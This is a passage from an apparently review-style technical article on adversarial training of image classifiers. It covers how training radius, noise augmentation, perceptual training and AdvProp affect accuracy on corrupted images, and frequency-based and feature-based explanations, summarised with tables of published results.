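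The size of the loss depends on the detector. A simple detector treats low confidence as the sign of an anomaly, so it easily confuses anomalies with familiar images that the network misclassifies. For this detector, Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 90.7% when the network classifies the familiar images correctly and 67.7% when it misclassifies them. Based on those averages, raising a network's clean error from 23.9% to 45.5%, as ℓ∞ training did in the PixMix appendix, would by itself lower AUROC by about five points, half of the observed fall. This calculation is only a rough guide, since it gives a fall of three points for the ℓ2 network, which lost only 0.8.

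Other detectors compare the network's internal activations on an image with those on the training images, and their performance depends much less on whether the prediction is right. One that measures the distance to the nearest training images scored 89.1% against correctly classified images and 84.0% against misclassified ones. Another, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% against both. Someone who needs both adversarial training and anomaly detection could avoid part of the loss by choosing a detector that does not rely on confidence.

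## Experiments that vary the training radius

The AugMix and PixMix papers each tested adversarial training at only one radius per norm, which was normal at the time. Before 2021, researchers who measured accuracy on corrupted images usually used published robust networks, whose developers had chosen the training radius to defend against attacks. These researchers reported conflicting results, and later experiments with smaller radii explain part of the conflict.

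### Conflicting results before 2021

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested three published networks on ImageNet-C. One was trained to resist universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
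|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet (universal perturbations) | 21.1% | 22.2% |

Leaving out the noise corruptions turned AlexNet's small gain into a small loss. On corrupted MNIST digits, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 75.6%, while its standard counterpart scored 86.9%. Rusak and colleagues concluded that resistance to attacks does not extend to common corruptions. They acknowledged that this contradicted two results from 2019. Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and Hendrycks and Dietterich had found a benefit from adversarial logit pairing on a smaller version of ImageNet.

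The studies used different training radii as well as different images. The ResNet-152 was trained at a radius of 16/255, according to Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*. That is four times the radius RobustBench uses for ImageNet. When Balaji and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 51.0% and mCE rose from 76.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training hardly changed accuracy on corrupted images, which went from 72.7% to 73.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 78.4% to 78.0% for a wide network.

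### Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at each radius

Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and tested each model on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy was 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% at 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual 8/255, so testing only 8/255 would have missed the benefit. Training at 1/255 removed about a third of the errors on corrupted images but raised clean error from 4.9% to 6.7%.

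The ℓ2 results show the same rise and fall.

| ℓ2 training radius | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% |
| 1 | 73.7% |

The best ℓ2 radius was 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over a CIFAR image can move each pixel value by less than half of one of its 256 levels. Even the usual radius gave almost five points more accuracy on corrupted images than standard training, so the choice of norm matters too. The larger WideResNet-28-10 gained slightly more than the ResNet-18. Its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 75.6% with standard training to 84.8% with the best ℓ∞ radius and 85.5% with the best ℓ2 radius.

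Calibration on corrupted images also improved. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.6% to 10.8% at 1/255 and to 10.5% with the best ℓ2 radius. On clean images it rose only from 2.9% to 3.9% and 3.7%, respectively. ECE on corrupted images tended to keep falling at larger radii, even as accuracy dropped. Kireev and colleagues expected this, since an inaccurate classifier can still be well calibrated.

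One main limit of the experiments is that the attack changed along with the radius. Kireev and colleagues trained with one-step attacks at small radii and switched to ten-step PGD at 8/255 and 10/255 to avoid catastrophic overfitting. One step is probably enough at 1/255, where the loss is close to linear. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 trained with plain FGSM at 2/255 had 90.8% clean accuracy and 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it had not collapsed.

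The other limit is that they chose each radius by its score on the 15 test corruptions, which the benchmark's rules discourage. As a check, they chose again using the four spare corruptions. They got the same radius in five of six cases and the same final accuracy in the sixth, ℓ∞ training on ImageNet photographs. But the spare corruptions are similar to the test corruptions, so the check does not show that the same radius would suit a different kind of corruption.

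### Why corruptions and attacks favour different radii

A network's accuracy on corrupted images depends on its clean accuracy and how much accuracy it loses to corruption. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, the standard network lost 20.5 points and the network trained at 1/255 lost 10.6. Balaji and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained at 8/255, lost 9.5 points. Increasing the radius from 1/255 to 8/255 therefore seems to reduce the loss by only about one more point, while clean accuracy falls by about ten. The comparison is approximate because the two groups used different training settings and averaged over different numbers of corruptions.

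The average corrupted CIFAR-10 image is about 5 away from the original in ℓ2 distance, fifty times the best training radius. To explain why such a small radius helps, Kireev and colleagues point to an argument by Ford and colleagues about Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. According to that argument, moving the decision boundary further from an image in the direction where it is closest also protects the image against much larger random changes.

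Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves a CIFAR image a total distance of about 2.8, but typically only 0.05 in any one direction. If the decision boundary is flat and 0.05 away, the noise carries the image across it 16% of the time. If training pushes the boundary out to 0.1, the figure drops to 2.3%. Fog and blur are not random noise, so this accounts for only part of the benefit.

An attacker moves the image straight towards the decision boundary, so a model whose boundary is 0.1 away from the image resists only changes smaller than 0.1. Resisting changes of 8/255 requires training at a radius near 8/255, even though this lowers clean accuracy more than training at a smaller radius. In *SORA* (2026), the clean accuracy of models trained with N-FGSM, a one-step method, fell from 87.4% at a radius of 4/255 to 79.1% at 8/255, 69.4% at 12/255 and 61.2% at 16/255.

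A network trained at 1/255 probably has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Balaji and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at radii from 1/255 to 8/255 in steps of 1/255 and found that small radii gave better clean accuracy but poor robustness, though they show the results only as a graph. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that a network trained at 8/255 had 53% accuracy under attack at that radius, 18% at twice the radius and 1% at four times. If the accuracy of a network trained at 1/255 falls similarly at the same multiples of its training radius, little would remain at 8/255. This extrapolation would be easy to test directly.

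Training with a different radius for each image offers a compromise. Balaji and colleagues raise an image's radius after an epoch if PGD fails to fool the network on it, and lower the radius if PGD succeeds. Images near the decision boundary end up with small radii. The table shows results for their ResNet-18, with a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
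|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed radius of 8/255 | 83.2% | 73.7% | 42.4% |
| Adaptive radii after a fixed-radius warm-up | 87.3% | 78.8% | 41.2% |
| Adaptive radii from the start | 89.6% | 81.1% | 38.1% |

Training with adaptive radii from the start made the network 7.4 points more accurate on corrupted images than training with a fixed radius, but 4.3 points less accurate under attack. Adaptive radii are therefore a better option than a fixed radius of 1/255 for someone who needs protection against both corruption and attacks. On ImageNet, the method lowered the ResNet-50's mCE from 95.5% to 85.2%, but standard training did better, at 76.7%.

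### Smaller gains on ImageNet-100, and the comparison with AugMix

Tuning the radius on all of ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on both data sets, with each adversarially trained network at its best radius. ECE is measured on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 corrupted | ImageNet-100 ECE |
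|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| AugMix without its consistency loss | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.9% | 86.7% | 52.3% | 7.5% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 88.6% | 6.5% | 88.4% | 59.3% | 1.9% |

On ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.2 points, which could be chance, and made calibration worse. ℓ2 training raised accuracy by 0.9 points, with all of the gain on the more severe corruptions. At the mildest severity, the ℓ2-trained network scored 70.1% and the standard network scored 70.9%. At the strongest, they scored 27.9% and 25.4%.

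The improvement in calibration from ℓ2 training also does not always persist after temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number, chosen here to make confidence match accuracy on clean images. With this scaling, ECE on corrupted ImageNet-100 images was 6.4% for the standard network, 6.5% for the ℓ2 network and 10.9% for the ℓ∞ network. On CIFAR-10 the advantage remained, with an ECE of 11.3% for the standard network and 5.8% for the ℓ2 network.

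On both data sets, AugMix was more accurate and better calibrated on corrupted images than either kind of adversarial training. Tuning the radius makes adversarial training a reasonable method for CIFAR-10 corruptions, but it still ranks below AugMix, as it did in the AugMix paper.

### Training on Gaussian noise

Adding random noise to the training images is simpler than running an attack, and studies of it had also reached conflicting results. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained ResNet-50 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range to half the images in each batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, which favours the method, but accuracy on the non-noise corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Clean accuracy barely changed. Ford and colleagues had found a much weaker effect when they added noise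 to every image.

Kireev and colleagues explain why the share of noisy images matters. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to an image of *d* values, has a length of about σ√*d*. For a CIFAR image and σ = 0.05, that is 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77, and the length rarely varies by more than a few per cent. Almost all the noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around the original. Training lowers the average loss in this shell but does not directly limit the loss closer to the original, where images with less noise lie.

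They saw this failure when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.05 in every image. Its loss was lowest on test images with almost exactly that much noise, and higher on images with more or less. They call this adaptation to one strength of noise σ-overfitting. Leaving half of each batch clean largely prevented it. With the best σ for each scheme, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5% when all the training images were noisy and 85.0% when half were.

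The failure was worse on ImageNet-100. With noise on every image, even the best σ gave 46.7% accuracy on corrupted images, below the 47.5% of standard training. With noise on half the images, accuracy on corrupted images rose to 55.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. The fix was also incomplete, because the loss still peaked at σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45.

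Adversarial training did not show this problem. Its objective covers the whole ball, including the original image at the centre, and its best ℓ2 radius is much smaller than the ℓ2 norm of the noise. Mixing clean images into the batches did not help in the CIFAR-10 tests.

Rusak and colleagues also combined the two ideas by training a small network to produce the noise distribution that most harms the classifier's performance. Training against this worst-case noise gave 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.4% for ordinary Gaussian noise. With the noise corruptions excluded, the figures were 47.7% and 47.1%, so searching for the worst noise helped little on other kinds of corruption.

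Training on noise does not always transfer to other corruptions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes transformers fine-tuned on images with either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. Despite the title, the training used no adversarial examples. Each network improved on the corruption it was trained on but not on the other. Each was trained at only one level of corruption, so σ-overfitting might have limited the transfer from noise.

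### Relaxed perceptual training

ℓ2 distance is a poor guide to how different two pictures look. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training with learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares the signals two images produce inside a neural network. LPIPS tracked the error rate of a standard network across severities better than ℓ2 distance did for every group of corruptions except noise.

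Keeping an attack within a fixed LPIPS distance is slow, because checking the limit means running a network. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), avoids this by changing the signals directly. If $g_1,\dots,g_K$ are successive parts of the network, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}L\Big(g_K\big(\dots g_2(g_1(x+\delta_1)+\delta_2)\dots+\delta_K\big),\,y\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta_k\|_2\le\varepsilon_k .$$

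The first change, $\delta_1$, alters the picture, and the others alter the signals between parts of the network. This is a relaxation because no real picture has to produce the altered signals. One forward and backward pass gives the gradient at each chosen layer, where the attack takes a single step of length $\varepsilon_k$. The network then trains on the picture with all these changes applied. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 for standard training, 1.3 for one-step ℓ2 training and 9.4 for an earlier perceptual method.

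On its own, RLAT reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, slightly more than ℓ2 training. It is more useful when combined with AugMix.

| Training | CIFAR-10 corrupted | ImageNet-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix without its consistency loss | 86.6% | 52.3% |
| The same with RLAT | 88.5% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with RLAT | 89.6% | 61.1% |

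RLAT also lowered ECE in all four cases. However, much of the improvement in accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from adversarial training in general. Adding ordinary ℓ2 training to AugMix gave 88.3% without the consistency loss and 89.0% with it, so changing the inner layers contributed 0.2 and 0.6 points. On ImageNet-100, adding RLAT to the complete AugMix method lowered clean accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%. RLAT also did not help on every kind of unfamiliar image. On artistic renditions of the ImageNet-100 classes, RLAT alone scored 33.1% and standard training scored 33.2%.

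### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial training to raise accuracy on clean images, with no aim of resisting attacks. They thought that it usually lowers clean accuracy because batch normalisation combines the averages of two unlike sets of images. Their method, AdvProp, gives clean and adversarial images separate normalisation layers:

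1. Run PGD on a clean batch, using the normalisation layers reserved for adversarial images.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main layers, and on the altered batch with the reserved ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, nearly all of which the two batches share.
4. After training, discard the reserved layers.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, ImageNet networks that range from the small B0 to the large B7. B7's clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%, and its mCE fell from 59.4% to 52.9%. B0's mCE fell from 70.7% to 66.2%. The baselines already used AutoAugment. These results show that adversarial images can help with corrupted photographs on the full ImageNet, although they helped little on ImageNet-100.

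The best radius depended on the size of the network. B0 reached 77.6% clean accuracy at a radius of one level and 77.1% at four. Trained without adversarial images, it reached 77.3%. B7 did slightly better at four levels than at one, and reached 85.3% at six. Small networks may lack the capacity to learn from stronger attacks.

Separate normalisation explains only part of the benefit. Training B7 on clean and adversarial images with shared normalisation layers gave 85.1% clean accuracy and an mCE of 56.0%, both better than standard training. Separate layers mattered more for a ResNet-50, where the shared version lost 3.2 points of clean accuracy and AdvProp, which keeps the layers separate, gained 0.4.

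On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues found that AdvProp and ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training at 1/255 had almost the same accuracy on corrupted images (82.9% and 82.7%), but AdvProp had higher clean accuracy (94.7% compared with 93.3%). AdvProp takes longer to train than a standard model. Xie and colleagues' five-step version needs seven pairs of forward and backward passes per batch instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that shortening the original method's training to compensate severely reduces its accuracy.

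### Pretrained transformers and other recent results

Wang and colleagues measured how adversarial fine-tuning at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 affects pretrained transformers' performance on corrupted images. They compared three methods. The first updates all the weights. The second, sparse fine-tuning, updates only the roughly 5% of weights with the largest gradients under attack. The third, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table gives results for their 85-million-weight transformer.

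| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 96.3% | 86.8% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial, all weights | 85.0% | 76.2% | 52.9% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, sparse | 82.6% | 74.0% | 52.0% | 25.7% |
| Adversarial, LoRA | 79.5% | 70.7% | 50.2% | 25.1% |

All three methods greatly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, corruption reduced the original transformer's accuracy by only 9.5 points, so adversarial training had much less sensitivity to remove than in a ResNet-18. Updating all the weights reduced this drop to 8.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 11.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, updating all the weights increased the drop from 29.1 to 30.8 points.

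The adversarially trained transformers were still more accurate than the original on images that were both corrupted and attacked. At the strongest severity on CIFAR-10-C, 20-step PGD reduced the original network's accuracy to 0%, compared with 25.2% after full adversarial training and 27.9% with the sparse method. Wang and colleagues trained only at a radius of 8/255, so their results don't show whether training at 1/255 would improve on the original transformer's 86.8%.

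Changing the adversarial training method may matter less for robustness to corruptions than changing the radius. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares several adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10-C. Plain adversarial training came second, 0.57 points behind the paper's new method. By comparison, Kireev and colleagues gained almost nine points by reducing the radius from 8/255 to 1/255.

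## Why adversarial training helps against noise and hurts against fog

An average over 15 corruptions can hide the fact that adversarial training helps with some and hurts with others. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. It classified 80.2% of images correctly behind simulated frosted glass, while a standard network classified 51.1% correctly. In the heaviest fog, the adversarially trained network scored 44.2% and the standard one 76.6%. This is partly because the two corruptions damage different details of a picture.

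### Broad patterns and fine detail

Any digital image can be written as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own direction, stripe width and strength. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the overall layout of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. In a CIFAR image, the highest frequency has 16 cycles, with neighboring pixels alternating between lighter and darker. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern.

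A row of pixels with values 118, 122, 118 and 122 has an average of 120 and a high-frequency pattern that alternates two levels below and above it. A blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour removes the pattern, leaving 120 everywhere, but hardly changes a slow drift from 100 to 140 across the whole picture. Blur therefore mostly removes high frequencies. Gaussian noise adds equally to all frequencies, but it does the most damage to fine detail because photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies.

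Networks can learn to classify images from either low or high spatial frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% on pictures reduced to blobs of colour, and above 50% on pictures with only high-frequency detail that people can barely see.

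### Adding one pattern at a time

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies a network is sensitive to by scaling a striped pattern to a fixed ℓ2 length, adding it to or subtracting it from each test image, and recording the error rate. They repeated this for every pattern and plotted the error rates on a map with the lowest frequencies in the centre. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 images and a length of 4. If that length applies to each colour channel separately, a typical pixel value changes by about 32 levels.

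The standard network made many errors when images were perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. Training against PGD or on Gaussian noise made networks far more resistant to higher-frequency perturbations but slightly less resistant to those at the very lowest frequencies. The contrast was sharper when random noise was confined to a band of frequencies. The standard network's error rate was less than half that of either other network with noise only in the lowest frequencies, but much higher than both with high-frequency noise.

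Yin and colleagues concluded that both kinds of training make a network rely more on low-frequency information. This should help when a corruption spoils fine detail and hurt when it alters the broad pattern of light and dark. To check this, they put a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of a network that had no adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the corruptions ordered from adversarial training's largest gain to its largest loss.

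| Images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Frosted glass | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
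| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 86.0% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 88.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
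| Average of the 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

Adversarial training's clean accuracy is 9.0 points below the standard network's, which explains some of its losses on corrupted images, such as the 7.9 points on brightness. The 17.3-point loss on fog is too large to explain this way. The low-pass filter also lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, as the frequency account predicts, but its loss on fog is only 8.1 points.

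The loss on contrast depends on the standard network used for comparison. It is 5.3 points in the table, but 15.2 points against Ford and colleagues' standard network, which has the same design and scored 92.2% on contrast. They also found that the gap grows with severity. The adversarially trained network was 8.2 points behind in the mildest fog, about the same as on clean images, but 32.4 points behind in the heaviest fog and 30.4 points behind at the most severe contrast setting. A network trained on Gaussian noise did even worse at these settings, scoring 38.0% in fog and 19.4% on contrast.

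On ImageNet, the file format affects how much training on noise lowers accuracy in fog. In the heaviest fog, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.6% when Ford and colleagues applied the fog in memory, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on the published JPEG files. JPEG compression adds small artefacts, which hurt the standard network more than the one trained on noise.

Training on altered images doesn't have to hurt accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations. The model trained this way scored 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast, and its average of 86.1% was higher than any in the table.

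### Where the frequency account falls short

Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", a random mixture of striped patterns in which each pattern is typically as strong as it is in fog. Training on this low-frequency noise made the network worse in fog, which suggests that weakness at low frequencies is not the whole problem.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
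| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The network became more resistant to single low-frequency patterns, but it lost 28 points in the heaviest fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the information in natural images is at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, but not low ones, without losing much information. Fog noise also copies only the strength of each pattern in fog, not the way the patterns line up to form a smooth haze, so training on the noise does not expose the network to that haze.

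Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) provide stronger evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by splitting the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels into frequencies. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies. A penalty on the gradient's higher frequencies produced the same pattern without adversarial examples. The table compares ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes, with fog and contrast at the second of five severities.

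| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial (ℓ2 radius of 3) | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |
| Penalty on higher frequencies | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% |

The penalised network relied on low frequencies and still did slightly better in fog than the standard one, so something about adversarial training other than a reliance on low frequencies must cause much of the harm. One possibility is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between parts of a picture, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences. This explanation fits the results but needs a direct test.

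Low frequencies do matter for some tasks. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes networks for tasks where texture identifies the class. Mild fog lowered their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing the low frequencies from the images improved it by up to 40%.

Adversarial changes aren't confined to fine detail either. Yin and colleagues found that PGD attacks on the adversarially trained network were strongest at low frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues found that attacks on standard convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), low-frequency and high-frequency attacks on models that combine images and text were about equally effective.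 A defence that only filters out fine detail therefore leaves a model open to many attacks.

### From errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples

Frequency also doesn't explain why training against tiny worst-case changes should help with much larger random ones. The argument by Ford and colleagues that Kireev and colleagues used to explain this gives an exact formula when the decision boundary is flat. Let *d* be the distance from an image to the boundary, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(*t*) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. The error rate in noise is then

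$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR image wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. This 1% error rate therefore implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

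The predicted and measured distances match less closely for some individual images. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a poodle is 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD could target any wrong class, it found a misclassified image only 0.024 away.

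The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Making noisy images robust therefore requires a very low error rate in noise. At σ = 0.1, for example, the rate must be below about three in ten million for half of the noisy images to be more than 0.5 away from an error. The bound applies to distances from noisy images, so it doesn't prove that clean images have adversarial examples nearby.

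This also suggests testing defences by measuring their accuracy in noise, which takes little compute. Ford and colleagues did this for several ImageNet defences that attackers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in noise. But a defence can fail this test and still work. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small changes, yet its accuracy in noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. The network's thresholds on pixel values break the test's assumption that the decision boundary is nearly flat.

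Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial task whose true class boundary they knew. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, but adversarial examples were almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to images that could occur in the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect. These results support the link between adversarial examples and noise, but not the broader idea that adversarial examples are just ordinary mistakes.

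### Useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse

A network may also be fragile because it has learned something true about its training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true under attack:

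$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but a change the attacker is allowed to make can reverse its relationship to the label. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem are an example.

To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

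The new network scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. A little of this could come from robust features that the attack had also changed. A stricter version gave every image of a class the same wrong label, such as labeling all dogs as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would misclassify real dogs, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny changes must have carried information that also applies to ordinary photographs.

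Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on these images produced a network with good accuracy with and without an attack. Both experiments fit Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by stopping a network from using useful but brittle patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" when they exploit a flaw in a particular network instead of a useful pattern in the data.

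### Medical images with and without these features

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues applied the relabelling experiment to five sets of medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (April 2026). For each set they trained one network in the standard way, one on relabelled images so that it could use only non-robust features, and one with TRADES at a radius of 4/255 so that it relied mainly on robust ones. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

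Networks using only non-robust features reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Standard networks, which could use all features, did best on clean images in all five datasets, but the ranking usually reversed on corrupted images.

| Images | Standard, ordinary | TRADES, ordinary | Standard, corrupted | TRADES, corrupted |
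|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered scores on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points and, in most sets, raised scores on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The exception was the chest X-rays, where the adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted images and the network limited to non-robust features did well. Non-robust features can therefore survive some corruptions, even though an attacker can easily reverse them.

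The gains are much larger than those on CIFAR-10, partly because the standard medical networks were fragile. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, and the corruptions were artificial. Mouton and colleagues note that training with data augmentation might narrow the gap. Their scores on corrupted images average over noise, blur, contrast and other changes, so adversarial training could still have reduced accuracy on images with altered contrast.

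### Training for the worst case or the average case

When random changes are the main concern, the obvious alternative to adversarial training is to train on random changes. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in PRBench, a benchmark of 222 models covering seven data sets and ten architectures. The benchmark's main score is the probability that a prediction stays correct when each pixel value changes at random within a given radius. The paper concludes that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for random changes, and suggests there may be little practical need for such methods.

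That conclusion depends on how PRBench scores networks. It counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the change, so errors on clean images don't lower the score. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the change. The table shows this share for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.08 and 0.12, or about 20 and 31 levels.

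| Training | Clean accuracy | Score at 0.08 | Share of all images at 0.08 | Score at 0.12 | Share of all images at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 76.2% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
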